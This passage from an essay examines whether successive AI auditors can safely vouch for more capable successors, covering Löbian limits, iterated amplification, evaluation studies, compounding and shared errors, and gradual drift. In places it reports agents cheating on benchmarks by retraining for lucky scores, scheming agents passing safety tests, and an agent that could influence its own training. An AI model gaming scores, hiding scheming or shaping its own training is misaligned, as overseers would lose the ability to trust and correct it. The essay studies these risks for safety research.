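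Every stronger system described so far keeps the axioms of the one it extends, which seriously limits an auditor's ability to criticize human methods. An auditor whose system includes all of PA can settle questions that PA leaves open. But if it refutes a theorem of PA, its own system is inconsistent, because that system also proves the theorem. The auditor can therefore show people results that their rules can't prove, but it can't show that one of those rules is wrong unless the rules are inconsistent.

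An auditor that finds fault with a rule has to drop it. Ultrafinitists, for example, doubt that every whole number has another one after it. If an auditor merely declines to use that axiom, people who accept PA can safely believe everything it proves from PA's other axioms, but the omission gives them no reason to give up the axiom themselves. If the auditor proves that there is a largest number, then by their own rules the auditor is mistaken, since PA proves in one line that there isn't one. They might still come to agree with the auditor after reflecting on what numbers are, but not because of a proof in PA that its system can be trusted.

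Extending a system has a milder drawback. Each step adds an assumption that the previous system could not prove, but the risk need not grow. If PA is sound, so is PA with reflection added, and so is every later system in a natural version of Turing's sequence, so someone who is right to trust the first system is right to trust them all. AI developers who replace one trained auditor with another can't rely on such a theorem, because training can change an auditor's rules of reasoning as well as add to them.

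## Can each generation of auditors vouch for the next?

Developers could instead ask each trained auditor to judge its successor. In this bootstrapping scheme, people would assess the first auditor, the first would assess a slightly better second, and so on, until the chain reached an auditor whose methods people could not have judged directly. Because of the Löbian obstacle, an auditor generally cannot prove that a successor like itself is sound, so each handover depends on the approving auditor's judgement.

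### Two chains and an earlier one

Bentham's Bulldog calls one version of this process the escalating ladder. Human philosophers design evaluations and grade AI systems on their philosophical competence, and developers modify the systems to do better. If philosophers can assess work above their own level, this should produce AIs somewhat more competent than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after. The graders are supposed to judge the quality of the reasoning and ignore whether they agree with its conclusion, unless the conclusion is so bad (for example, that the earth is flat) that the reasoning must have gone wrong.

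Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar chain for alignment research and argue that it could end in disaster even if no agent ever tries to sabotage the research. Agent N and human researchers study how to align a more capable Agent N+1. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first the agents mostly run experiments, and people decide what the results mean. Later the agents propose research directions and write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

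Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed an earlier form, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system. Developers train a new system to produce the combined answer directly, and the person then works with copies of that system. If every question splits into ten, three rounds produce a system that does the work of answering a thousand small questions. In each round the person and the ten copies should together be more capable than the system being trained, so nobody has to judge work above their level. But the questions have to split into parts that a person can answer correctly, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety assessments can be split this way. One part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about Agent N+1, and experts could easily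 disagree about that.

### Recognising better reasoning than one's own

The ladder and the research programme both need evaluators that can recognise reasoning better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do this, since knowing that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at his level.

Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's considered views with new arguments. The student assesses each argument only by their own standards and usually finds it better than their original reason for the view. Because the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, the student can conclude that the adviser is more expert.

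The ability to recognise work better than one's own might run out at higher levels of competence. Suppose philosophers can recognise work up to ten points better than their own on some scale of competence, the first AIs can recognise work up to five points better than theirs, and the margin keeps halving with each generation. Then no generation vouched for in this way could be more than twenty points above the philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ability could run out, but would find it a bit surprising if a pattern that holds in philosophy and other fields abruptly stopped.

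### Can AIs judge research proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, the preferences a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside that discussion 68% of the time.

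The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best. But it suggests that a model can lead in other work without being good at judging research proposals.

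When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure and its overall score imply that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

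Comparing a model's judgements with the researchers' preferences tests whether it could stand in for them, not whether they are right. A model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with their mistakes. But this hardly helps anyone who wants to build a chain of auditors. A judge that was always right would score 60% only if the researchers' labels were right 60% of the time, and these were the preferences they felt surest about. People that unreliable would be poor graders for the first generation, and if their labels are mostly right, the models would be poor graders for the next.

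The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more effort. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time would help with some disagreements, such as the 17% that arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might settle those. But 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and there may be no fact about who was right.

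AI models look much better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The two tests used different models and tasks, and in *TasteVal* a model could learn from each experiment before planning the next. Still, the ladder assumes that recognising good work is easier than doing it, and on these tests AI models seem to find recognising it harder.

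### When a benchmark does the judging

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a research task that was easier to evaluate. The agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and benchmarks measured whether each method worked. Models trained with the winning methods also beat the original models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and in most cases did better in a separate AI-run audit.

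Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The comparison favoured the AIs, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. The agents' most common way of cheating was to retrain with the same method to try for a better score by chance, much like testing twenty genes and reporting only the ones that pass.

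Chen and colleagues also tried one step of a real chain. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

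This is good evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one when people can say what is wrong and measure it. But the researchers chose the ten failures that the audit covered, so Sonnet did not have to decide what counted as alignment. Chen and colleagues point out that a new failure at the frontier may have no benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with nothing to optimise. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in human methods would have the same problem.

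### How errors accumulate

Suppose a chain has 20 handovers, each with a 98% chance of being sound. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Raising this to 95% would require each handover to be about 99.7% reliable.

The 67% figure is too low if later generations repair earlier mistakes, as scientists often do. If each generation has an even chance of finding and repairing a fault it inherits, the final auditor is about 96% likely to be sound. Bowkis and colleagues warn against relying on such repairs in alignment, where a mistake may become apparent only after deployment.

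A fault that every generation shares is worse because none of them will repair it. Suppose the philosophers who start a ladder give moral intuitions too much weight and mark down any AI that gives them less. The AIs that pass will tend to mark their successors the same way, and the twentieth generation may be no closer to noticing the mistake than the first.

Shared faults also make each handover look safer than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. For illustration, suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. But if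 there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming agent would then pass every test, ten passes reduce it only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher than with independent tests. Further papers based on the same theory could never bring it below about 2.4%.

The stated uncertainty in each paper could be correct, and reviewers could still go wrong by combining the papers as if they were independent. People can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but other connections are harder to find. Three papers may depend on one another in a way that researchers would miss by comparing them two at a time. A new capability can also undermine many papers at once. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would fail. Reviewers could assess only the few papers that an agent picks as most important, but they would then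 be trusting its choice.

Training makes shared faults harder to see. In the earlier example of training on human approval, one round left 8 of the 80 errors reviewers could see and all 20 they could not. If the next reviewers have the same blind spots and training again removes nine-tenths of the errors they can see, about one visible error remains along with the 20 invisible ones. The chain's records would show errors falling from 80 to 8 to 1, while the true total fell from 100 to 28 to 21. Agents may eventually also design the measures people use to judge alignment. A flaw in one measure would then affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

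### Choosing advisers who share one's faults

Nguyen describes how something similar can happen to a person. Someone with poor moral judgement looks for good advisers, and is most impressed by people who share their mistaken views and express them more convincingly. The advisers strengthen those views, which the person then uses to choose the next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A person can fall into one without laziness or bad faith, even while conscientiously checking their opinions with others.

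The danger arises when people rely on experts to check their judgement, use that same judgement to choose the experts, and have no independent way to discover that both are wrong. A chain of auditors meets the first two conditions by design, but whether it meets the third depends on the subject. In engineering, a bad design eventually fails in a way anyone can see. On a cognitive island such as ethics, an auditor with bad judgement could approve a worse successor, and no failed prediction would reveal the mistake.

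This also limits what the student's experience with the adviser can show. The student was right to trust the adviser if the student could already judge arguments reasonably well. A student whose judgment of arguments was badly distorted could have the same experience with a skilled fanatic.

One possible escape is to stop choosing advisers and listen to everyone equally. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that tested this idea. It worked only if people's confidence matched how often they were right. Otherwise, the most stubbornly held beliefs spread. Developers who polled many unselected AIs could have the same problem, since confident auditors aren't necessarily accurate.

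### How to make a chain safer

The best argument for building a chain anyway is that people may be able to manage these risks. One way is to make each agent only slightly more capable than the last, so that the research needed to align Agent N+1 may be within Agent N's reach. But smaller steps mean more handovers. Forty handovers that are each 99% reliable give the same 67% overall as twenty at 98%. Halving the size of the steps therefore improves the chain only if it more than halves the risk at each one. At 99.5% reliability, forty handovers would give 82%.

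Another way is to build several chains of auditors and trust them where they converge, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests. An experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, summarised in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), illustrates why separate lineages could help. The experiment used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. An auditor descended from the model it is checking may therefore be a poor judge of the faults they share.

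Those fixations were artificial, and each belonged to only one of the two models. Chains that learned from the same human writing may share faults that comparing them would not reveal, and earlier experiments found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The comparison is most useful when the chains begin with people who disagree. If a Kantian and a utilitarian each started a chain and the two reached opposite verdicts on the pig experiment, people would at least know that the answer depended on who did the first grading.

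Checks from outside the chain can catch faults that all the lineages share, if the checkers know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and seeing whether the agents reach the known results. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with the agents' help. If developers repeated such tests every few generations, they could notice when the chain had become worse at catching errors and return to an earlier auditor. They would still have to judge whether an auditor that finds planted errors would also find errors that nobody knows how to plant.

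### Correction or drift?

Even a carefully built chain of auditors can change a method so gradually that nobody objects. Suppose philosophers give moral intuitions a weight of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each auditor accepts any successor whose weight is within five points of its own, and each successor's weight is three points lower. After ten generations the weight is 20. Every auditor approved its successor, but the philosophers would have rejected the last auditor at the start.

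The philosophers might have been wrong to reject it. People do come to accept critics they would once have dismissed, and a student who changes their mind after years of argument may have learned a great deal. But the acceptability of every step does not show that anyone in the chain was learning. If the successors had come out three points higher, the same rule would have approved a weight of 80.

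Developers could test for this by offering each auditor two possible successors, one that gives intuitions slightly more weight and one that gives them slightly less. If the auditor approves both as readily, its approval is no evidence that the chain is moving in the right direction. If it consistently prefers one and can explain why, people still need to examine the explanation, because a biased auditor would also have a consistent preference.

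They could also take the last auditor's criticism directly to the people who started the chain. A researcher who had never heard of correcting for multiple tests might reject an auditor that condemned a paper with twenty accurate p-values. But that researcher could run the same procedure on random numbers and see within an afternoon that the chain had found a real fault, without having to trust any of the auditors in between.

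This shortcut may not work for some sound criticisms. If the auditor's reasons use concepts that took ten generations to develop, people may have to learn those concepts before they can judge the criticism. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards concepts and structures that people do not know. By the time people understood such an assessment, they might have adopted the auditor's standards along with its concepts. Their old views might then seem naive to them, as the student's did, but this would be just as likely if the auditor had misled them.

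A safer arrangement would keep some reviewers away from the auditors' teaching and ask the reviewers who had learned the new concepts to defend the change to them. The untaught reviewers would have reason to take the new method seriously if the taught ones could explain what the old method got wrong and do better on checkable questions. But if the taught reviewers could say only that the old method no longer appealed to them, the others could not tell whether their colleagues had learned something or had merely come to think like the auditor.
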